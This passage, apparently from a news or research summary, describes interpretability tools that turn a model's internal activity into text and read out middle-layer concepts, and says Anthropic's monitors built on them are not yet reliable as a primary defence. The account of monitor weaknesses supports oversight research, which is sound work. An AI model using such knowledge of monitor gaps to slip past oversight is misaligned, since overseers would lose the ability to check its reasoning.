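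Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe a related tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It was better than earlier versions at finding intermediate results that the model used in its reasoning.

These tools depend more on what a model represents than on how it computes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
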